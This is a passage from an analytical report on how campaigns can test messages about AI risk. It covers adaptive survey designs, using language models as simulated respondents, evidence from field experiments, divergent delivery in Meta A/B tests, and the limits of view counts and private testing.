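This design takes 32,000 people and gives each finalist 7,500 readers, whereas an equal split would give each of the 16 messages 2,000. However, a good message could be eliminated by chance in the first round.

A test that sends more readers to the leading text can also pick a false winner if public opinion shifts partway through. Suppose two texts are equally persuasive, and 500 people read each on Monday, when half of all readers say yes. Text B happens to be slightly ahead, so on Tuesday the computer gives it to 900 people and Text A to 100. Overnight, news of an AI accident has raised support to 60% whichever text people read. Over both days, Text B scores 56% and Text A 52%, only because more of Text B's readers saw it on Tuesday. The tester can avoid this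 mistake by comparing the texts within each day and then averaging the daily differences.

That requires a record of each person's chance of seeing each text. In 11 of the experiments that Hewitt and colleagues analysed, Swayable added or removed an advertisement partway through and then changed these chances in ways the researchers could not easily reconstruct. The researchers had to discard all the data collected after the change.

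Checking the results five times and stopping at the first significant difference raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 14%. A plan that allows early looks should state how many there will be and set a stricter threshold for each. Adaptive designs are useful for finding a promising message, and an ordinary test on new people can then measure how well it works.

### Simulated respondents as a first screen

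Language models make it much cheaper to narrow down a list of messages. A tester describes a person to the model, shows it a message, asks how that person would answer a question, and repeats this for as many invented people as needed. American campaigns already do this. Republicans have used a service called Aaru to predict how voters will respond to advertisements, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*.

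The strongest evidence in favour is a study in Nature led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar. According to Bickley, an academic at Queensland University of Technology, the researchers had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones but were about twice as large. Combining the predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone. GPT-4 is several generations old, so current models may well do better.

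Two smaller studies also found that models often get the direction of an effect right. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) recovered the directions of effects in three foreign-policy experiments and recommends simulations for finding treatments worth testing on people. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) found that models reproduced several directions, but the sizes of the effects varied from model to model. Direction alone is little help to a campaign comparing AI warnings, because nearly all of them move opinion the same way and the campaign needs to know which moves it most.

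In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three models imitate 59,508 participants in a climate experiment that tested 11 interventions in 62 countries. The models predicted individual people's answers about as well as simple regressions fitted to human data did. But their estimates of the interventions' average effects were off by about nine points, compared with just over four for the regressions. An error of nine points would hide any plausible difference between the orangutan and the chimpanzee.

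The models were worst at predicting action. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking environmental action was only 0.11 among real people but 0.39 among simulated ones, so the models overstated how closely action is tied to belief. When Li and Ji edited interventions to reverse their persuasive force, the predicted effects on action did not consistently reverse. A campaign that wants signatures or phone calls therefore has particular reason to be sceptical of a simulation. Li and Ji used small, cheap models that are now old, and stronger ones may make these mistakes less often.

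Researchers have checked current models mainly on a different task, predicting poll results. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared 16 models with random samples of people on 250 recent poll questions. The best model was as accurate as a random sample of 49 people, which has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. In a message test, part of a model's error might cancel out, because it would affect the answers to both texts. But that isn't a safe assumption, because Li and Ji found almost no relation between how realistic simulated answers were and how accurately they predicted effects.

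Simulating more people barely reduces the error. When Morris and colleagues went from 500 simulated respondents to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7. Adding other models barely helps either, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Bang and colleagues' 16 models together were worth 50 people, one more than the best model alone. A campaign that entered 100,000 simulated readers into the usual formulas would find "significant" differences everywhere, and all of them could be wrong.

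Errors are largest on the kinds of questions AI campaigners most need help with. Morris and colleagues' estimates came within about two points on approval of President Trump, which pollsters ask about constantly, but missed by 12.8 points on whether people had heard about recent events in Venezuela. Opinion about AI also responds to events that may not be in a model's training data. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, simulated voters missed the margins in 14 races by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same date. Verasight sells interviews with real people, so it has an interest in such results, but it finalized its forecasts five weeks before the election.

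Simulated surveys are even less accurate for subgroups. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) reports for Pew Research Center that they are especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. In the companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups, but Verasight's simulated voters understated them. A tester therefore can't correct the errors by always widening or always narrowing the gaps.

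Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, also propose using simulations to make a human experiment more precise instead of replacing it. Researchers would use the model's prediction for each participant like the answer to a baseline question, and the better the model predicts individuals, the fewer participants they would need. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, built a simulated copy of each participant from answers to 500 questions. Across 19 studies, the copies' answers had an average correlation of about 0.2 with the real person's. At that level, the campaign would still need 96% as many people, a much smaller reduction than it would get by asking participants one question beforehand.

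Screening drafts remains the most promising use of a model's predictions. If the predictions had a correlation of 0.5 with the messages' true effects, and those effects had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best ten of 50 drafts by prediction would average about a third of a point above the full set. The campaign would gain nearly as much as from testing on 40,000 people, at almost no cost. With a correlation of 0.2, the gain would be about 0.14 points.

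Nobody appears to have measured this correlation for AI risk messages. It could be low, since developers train their models in how to talk about AI, and this training may affect the models' predictions of how the public will react. A campaign can check for this by adding a few randomly chosen drafts that the model rejected to the human test. If they do as well as the drafts the model selected, the campaign should stop using the model to choose.

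## From surveys to real audiences

In a survey experiment, researchers pay people to read a message and question them within minutes. Outside the survey, people can scroll past the message and opponents can answer it. Weeks may pass before anyone votes or signs anything, and the news also reaches people who never saw the message. A campaign can therefore use a survey to find its best draft and still not know how many people that draft will persuade.

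### Attention, opponents and news

Suppose Video A raises support for AI regulation by four points among people who watch it, and Video B raises it by two. Video A does better in a survey, where everyone has to watch. But only 5% of people who come across Video A on their phones watch it, compared with 20% for Video B. For every 1,000 people who come across each video, A adds two supporters and B adds four. Weekend Reading's *Bringing a Survey to a Gun Fight*, a critique of poll-driven campaigning, criticizes message testers for ignoring how messages spread.

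Opponents of strict AI regulation have plenty of money to respond to AI risk messages. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise unlimited sums to influence elections), has received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Industry-backed super PACs call AI safety advocates "doomers" and accuse them of holding back American progress, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. AI Impacts' first poll, which included counterarguments, suggests that such replies could matter a good deal, since most people whose estimates changed became less worried.

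Some surveys include opposing messages. CWCP's *Kitchen Table Populism Wins* describes one in which every respondent first saw a Republican message on immigration or government waste, then rated Democratic messages drawn at random from a pool of 13. This is more realistic than testing a message alone, but because everyone saw an opposing message, the survey can't show how much the opposition weakened each appeal. An AI campaign could measure this by showing a rebuttal to a random half of the respondents who see each warning. If one warning gains five points alone and one point after the rebuttal, while another gains three points either way, the second is the better choice for a contested debate.

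A control group accounts for news that shifts opinion in both arms, but news can also make a message less effective. For example, a leaflet about the Hugging Face break-in will have little effect on people who heard about it on television the night before.

### What 49 field experiments found

Political scientists have measured how much effect messages still have despite these obstacles in election campaigns. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier studies of real campaigns with nine new ones. Most of the studies were randomized, and the campaigns contacted American voters by mail, phone, television, online ads or home visits.

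In the earlier studies, contact during the last two months before a general election raised support for the campaign's candidate by an average of 0.13 percentage points (95% interval −0.29 to 0.55), or about one voter in 800. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the true effect is zero.

Most of that precision comes from one large experiment with mailings, which carries about 70% of the weight in the average. Without it, the average recalculated from the published figures is about 0.4 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 1.2. The field experiments are therefore consistent with an effect of about half a point, which is close to what the surveys of presidential advertisements found, but they rule out the large effects that campaign consultants tend to promise.

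Four of the studies measured opinion soon after early contact and again later. Three of them also tested the same kind of contact close to the election. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

| Contact | Early contact, measured soon after | Early contact, measured later | Contact near the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post, state legislature | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television, governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
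| Doorstep visits, US Senate in Ohio | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Doorstep visits, state legislature special election | 5.8 | 1.9 | not measured |

Only the effects in the first column are statistically significant. The effects of the television advertisements disappeared within a week. Kalla and Broockman conclude that campaigns rarely persuade voters close to an election, and that the effects of earlier persuasion fade.

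The estimates have standard errors of one to three points, so regression to the mean probably exaggerates the fading somewhat. But all four shrank by at least two-thirds, and chance probably doesn't explain all of that. A five-point gain in a survey is unlikely to still be five points a month later.

### Why AI may be different

Kalla and Broockman give two reasons why voters in general elections are hard to persuade. Most voters learn all they want to know about a candidate from the party label beside the name, and by the last weeks of a campaign, voters have already heard the arguments they care to remember.

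Neither reason applies as strongly to AI. In a survey reported in Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), 72% of Harris voters and 68% of Trump voters agreed that a small group of private technology companies should not decide alone how AI develops. The subject is also unfamiliar, since 79% of respondents in another of the firm's surveys had not heard enough about Anthropic to have an opinion of it.

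Ballot measures, on which people vote directly for or against a law, are a closer match because the ballot shows no party label. Campaign contact raised support in these votes by an average of 3.2 points (interval 1.4 to 5.0). More than half of the 23 estimates come from a single study of mailings, so the average is less well supported than the number of estimates suggests. Even so, it is more encouraging for AI campaigners than the general election results.

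The ballot studies can't show whether the gains would have lasted, because the campaigns contacted people close to the vote. The best hint comes from a Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, where voters also couldn't use party labels to choose. Doorstep visits raised support for one candidate by about 11 points after a week and nine points in the last week of the campaign. Chance could easily account for the later figure, but the estimate didn't collapse as it did in Ohio.

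AI may become a partisan issue. Curi (2026), in *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races*, reports polls in four swing districts where voters trusted Democrats more than Republicans, by seven to ten points, to hold AI executives accountable. If the parties take clear sides, opinions on AI regulation may become as hard to change as people's votes for Congress.

### How an advertising platform runs an A/B test

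A campaign that wants to test messages on people in ordinary life will probably think first of Facebook or Google, which offer A/B tests at no charge beyond the cost of the advertisements. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, explain how the tests work at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram:

1. The campaign uploads two advertisements and chooses an audience, a budget and a goal, such as reaching many people or collecting sign-ups.
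2. The platform randomly splits the audience. Half may see only Advertisement A and half only Advertisement B.
3. Each time someone opens the app, the platform holds an auction among the advertisements that person may see. A bid counts for more if the platform predicts that this person will respond.
4. The person sees the winner, which is often an advertisement for something else entirely.
5. The platform counts the clicks or sign-ups it credits to each advertisement and reports the totals.

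The random split determines which advertisement each person may see, but the auction then selects who in each group actually sees it. An advertisement about losing control of AI may go mostly to people who read about technology, and one about chatbots and children mostly to parents. Researchers call this divergent delivery. If parents are quicker to sign petitions of any kind, the advertisement about children can get more signatures even if it is less persuasive.

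In *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, Braun and Schwartz (2024) use invented figures to show how badly such tests can mislead. The audience in their example consists of "Poets" and "Quants", and the table shows how many extra responses each advertisement causes.

| | Effect on Poets | Effect on Quants | Quants among those who saw it | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words advertisement | 12 | 31 | 42% | 20 |
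| Numbers advertisement | 8 | 29 | 74% | 24 |

The Words advertisement works better on both Poets and Quants. The Numbers advertisement gets the better overall result because the platform showed it mostly to Quants, who respond more to both advertisements. If 57% of the viewers of each advertisement had been Quants, Words would have won 23 to 20. The campaign couldn't discover the mistake from its results, because the platform doesn't report which viewers are Poets and which are Quants.

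Braun and Schwartz saw the problem in a 2018 test of recruitment advertisements for the City of Detroit. They ran 14 advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, which reached 96,150 people in three weeks. Women made up 52.2% of those who saw the advertisements for domestic violence officers and 47.4% of those who saw the ones for patrol officers. Even the two placebo advertisements, for local charities, reached different audiences (57.0% and 50.8% women). These gaps are modest, but gender is one of the few traits the platform reports, and the audiences may have differed more in traits it does not report.

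Burtch and colleagues, four of whom work for Meta, could see those traits. Across 181,890 A/B tests, they compared the audiences on 86 characteristics, most of them internal scores that Meta uses to target ads. In 22% of the comparisons, the two audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations.

The problem may be worse for political messages. *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers spent more than $13,000 on political ads and found that Facebook showed them mainly to users it predicted would agree. Facebook may have changed its system since then. If it hasn't, a warning about AI will mostly reach people who are already worried, and reaching sceptics will cost more.

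### When a platform test is still useful

Divergent delivery does no harm if a campaign only wants to know which advertisement to keep running on the same platform with the same settings, because the platform will go on choosing viewers in the same way. The test result becomes misleading when the campaign uses it to choose the wording of a leaflet or to tell other groups which argument persuades people.

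Meta also offers a "lift test", which adds a control group. Meta keeps a random part of the audience from seeing the advertisement, then compares everyone in the two groups, whether or not they saw it. Burtch and colleagues found almost no imbalance in 3,204 of these tests. A lift test can therefore show whether an advertisement worked on the audience Meta chose for it. Braun and Schwartz point out that it doesn't show which of two advertisements is better, because each one's effect comes from a different audience.

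Lift tests usually measure visits, installations and purchases, which reveal little about what people believe. One version uses a survey on the platform instead. An AI campaign could use it to ask about regulation, but the results would still cover only the people who answer.

Researchers disagree about whether an A/B test on a platform can ever isolate the effect of the wording. Braun and Schwartz say that experimenters cannot switch off the platform's predictions. Burtch and colleagues reply that those predictions have little effect under the right settings. They say experimenters should optimize the campaign for reach instead of sign-ups, keep the budget, schedule and audience identical, choose by hand where the advertisements appear, and show each person an advertisement only about once. They found only three recent tests with settings this strict, plus 17 older ones, and saw no clear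 imbalance in either set.

That evidence is encouraging but thin, and Burtch and colleagues advise against treating such a test as proof. They suggest comparing the age and gender mix of the two audiences, which any campaign can do. If either differs by more than 1.5 standard errors, the audiences probably differ in hidden ways too.

*The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), an experiment on how the comments under a social media post affect behaviour, used a further precaution. The researchers chose a limited area and spent enough over several weeks to reach nearly everyone in it, which left the platform hardly any choice about who saw the advertisement.

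### Randomizing places

A campaign can keep the platform from determining who is compared by randomly choosing which towns get its advertisements and then surveying residents of all the towns. The platform may still select which residents see the advertisements within a town, but the researcher surveys people regardless of what they saw. This design also captures what happens when residents discuss the message with one another.

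Its weakness is that neighbours resemble one another, so 100 people in one town tell the researcher less than 100 people scattered across the country. If *m* people answer in each town and the correlation between their answers is ρ, the survey is worth only as much as one with

total respondents / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent people. With 4,000 respondents in 40 towns and a correlation of 0.02, that is about 1,340 people, and the campaign could reliably detect only a difference of about eight points. The same 4,000 interviews spread over 400 towns would be worth about 3,400 people and could detect a difference of five points.

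Kalla and Broockman suggest randomizing whole legislative districts to test an entire strategy. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured the effect of one extra contact, and many contacts might add up to an effect that no experiment testing one contact could detect.

### Randomized invitations

Nobody can force people to watch a video at home, but a campaign can randomly choose whom to invite. Suppose it recruits a panel, invites half of it to watch a public video, and surveys everyone later. Of the invited people, 40% watch, compared with 10% of the others, who come across the video on their own. Support for regulation is 52% among the invited and 50.5% among the rest. The effect on people who watched because of the invitation is

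(52 − 50.5) / (0.40 − 0.10) = 5 points.

The calculation assumes that the invitation by itself changes nobody's mind. Comparing viewers with non-viewers instead would be a mistake, because the viewers chose to watch.

This method needs many more people than a survey that makes everyone watch, which can detect a five-point effect with about 1,570 people per arm. The campaign would need about 17,400 per arm, because the invitation changes whether people watch in only 30% of cases, and the required number is inversely proportional to the square of that share.

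Kalla and Broockman's nine studies included experiments that avoided much of this waste. Their partner, the canvassing organisation Working America, first recruited voters by post for an online survey on many subjects. Canvassers then visited them and opened every conversation in the same way. They continued with either the political message or an unrelated one only after the right person had come to the door. The researchers could therefore exclude everyone who hadn't opened the door from both arms.

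A campaign could copy this before it releases a video. It would send everyone the same invitation, with a link that leads a random half to the warning and the other half to a video on something else. If 40% click, about 3,900 invitations per arm would be enough. But the invitation has to be vague about the subject, so the viewers won't be exactly the same people who would have chosen a video about AI.

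### Asking again weeks later

All of these designs are much more informative if the campaign asks the same question again after a month. Working America asked dozens of questions on political, social and cultural issues in its surveys, so respondents had little reason to connect the surveys with the person who had come to their door. It gave respondents gift cards to keep them answering. The campaign should also check that a similar share of people in each arm answers the follow-up survey.

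How long an effect has to last depends on the campaign's goal. Fading hardly matters if the campaign asks viewers to phone their senator that afternoon, but a result measured the same afternoon is of almost no use if the campaign hopes to change how people vote next year.

### What view counts measure

Most AI risk campaigns have no evidence like this and rely on view counts. ControlAI's sponsored episode of SciShow drew 1.8 million views, and its other paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. These are excellent figures for reach. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, on a "massive awareness gap with the public", and videos can close that gap only if many people watch them.

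The figures don't show whether anyone changed their mind. If each of the 1.8 million views came from a different person and the episode raised support for regulation by two percentage points, it persuaded 36,000 people. If the increase was 0.2 points, it persuaded 3,600. The view count would be the same in either case, and also if the episode had reduced support.

A sponsor also buys an audience that already exists. Many SciShow viewers would have watched that week's episode whatever it was about, so the view count partly measures the channel's popularity. Before a release, ControlAI and the channel could recruit a few thousand subscribers for a survey and randomly invite half of them to an early showing. This would give them an estimate of how much each view affects the viewer, which would help ControlAI decide whether to pay for another sponsorship.

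### Blue Rose Research's tests

Political firms test messages about AI at scale. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, a slide deck from March 2026, pools survey experiments on more than 1,000 short videos from the previous 15 months. The firm sorted the videos by topic and plotted how much each one increased support for Democrats. "AI-specific populism" increased it the most.

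This is probably the largest body of tests that includes messages about AI, but it measures whether messages win votes for Democrats, which is not what AI risk campaigners need to know. A video can win those votes by attacking billionaires without changing what anyone thinks about AI, and a video that persuades supporters of both parties to favour regulation might win Democrats no votes. A campaign that needs Republican votes in Congress could harm itself by copying the video that wins the most votes for Democrats.

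The example script is also about job loss rather than existential risk. It predicts that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then promises a guaranteed job, health care and protection from losing one's home, at the expense of corporations and billionaires. Viewers may have liked the promises and ignored the prediction. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), a think tank's attack on the deck, objects that the 75% figure has no credible basis and accuses the firm of "optimizing disinformation". The objection to the figure is serious, but it doesn't show that the firm mismeasured the video's effect on votes.

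Blue Rose Research gives no sample sizes or margins of error for these experiments. Its deck on data centres, made for the climate coalition America Is All In, has the same gap. That deck reports how far various messages raised support in tests for Democratic candidates for governor:

| Message | Gain in support |
|---|---|
| People, not machines, should make decisions about health care, jobs and legal rights | 1.9 points |
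| Protect people from AI scams and deepfakes | 1.7 points |
| Put children's safety first | 1.3 points |
| Stop data centres that shift costs onto local communities | 0.6 points |
| Use AI to prepare for extreme weather | 0.4 points |

The gap between the top and bottom messages is 1.5 points. Blue Rose Research's *New Research on Gas Prices* (2026) describes another of the firm's tests, which tried 21 messages on 5,474 people. If each person had seen only one message, each message would have had about 260 readers, and the difference between two messages would have had a standard error of about four points. The firm may get far more precise results by showing people several messages or using their earlier answers. Without those details, an outsider can't tell whether the ranking in the table reflects real differences between the messages.

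### A "test" that cost $4 million

Journalists use the word "test" more loosely. In October 2026, Curi reported that a $4 million advertising campaign would "test the power of AI anxiety on voters". The Democratic group Tomorrow Together planned to attack four Republican members of Congress from Wisconsin, Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan for voting for a budget bill that would have blocked state AI regulation for ten years. It chose this message after polling the four districts.

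Nothing in the report suggests a control group, so if a Republican lost, nobody could tell whether the advertisements were responsible. Randomizing the districts would not have helped much, because there are only six ways to choose two districts out of four. Both districts with advertisements would do better than both without one time in six by luck alone. Tomorrow Together could instead have withheld the advertisements from a random selection of neighbourhoods within each district and compared the votes there with those in the other neighbourhoods.

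The rest of the midterm advertising is even harder to learn from, because the AI industry spent much of its money on advertisements about other subjects. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that those funded by AI super PACs often didn't mention AI. Money from Leading the Future helped promote a Democrat in Utah who "fought back against MAGA" and a Republican "MAGA warrior" in Texas. Groups linked to the rival Public First Action, which wants more AI regulation and has received $40 million from Anthropic, also tailored their advertisements to each party's voters.

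According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on a single candidate in New York, Alex Bores. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Because the networks chose where to spend, differences in results between places with and without their advertisements would mostly reflect those choices rather than the advertisements' effect.

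### Tests that outsiders never see

The super PACs may have left AI out of their advertisements because private tests showed that mentioning it lost votes, or they may equally have followed a consultant's hunch. Outsiders cannot tell which from the advertisements.

Campaigns have good reasons to keep results private. Knowing which message works is more useful if opponents don't know it too, and the client who paid for a test usually decides what happens to the results. Nobody gets credit for an unsuccessful test, either. When Kalla and Broockman asked colleagues for field experiments, they learned of at least five that had found no effect and had never been written up. The 146 advertising experiments that Hewitt and colleagues analysed became public only because a testing company shared its archive with researchers.

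So the small number of published tests of AI risk messages is weak evidence of how many have been run. ControlAI, MIRI or the Future of Life Institute could have run dozens or none. Outsiders can assess what campaigns have published, but they could learn more if campaigns disclosed just the date of each test, the number of messages and participants, and the outcome measured. Campaigns could do this without revealing which wording won, and readers who saw an impressive result would know how many tests the campaign had run to get it.
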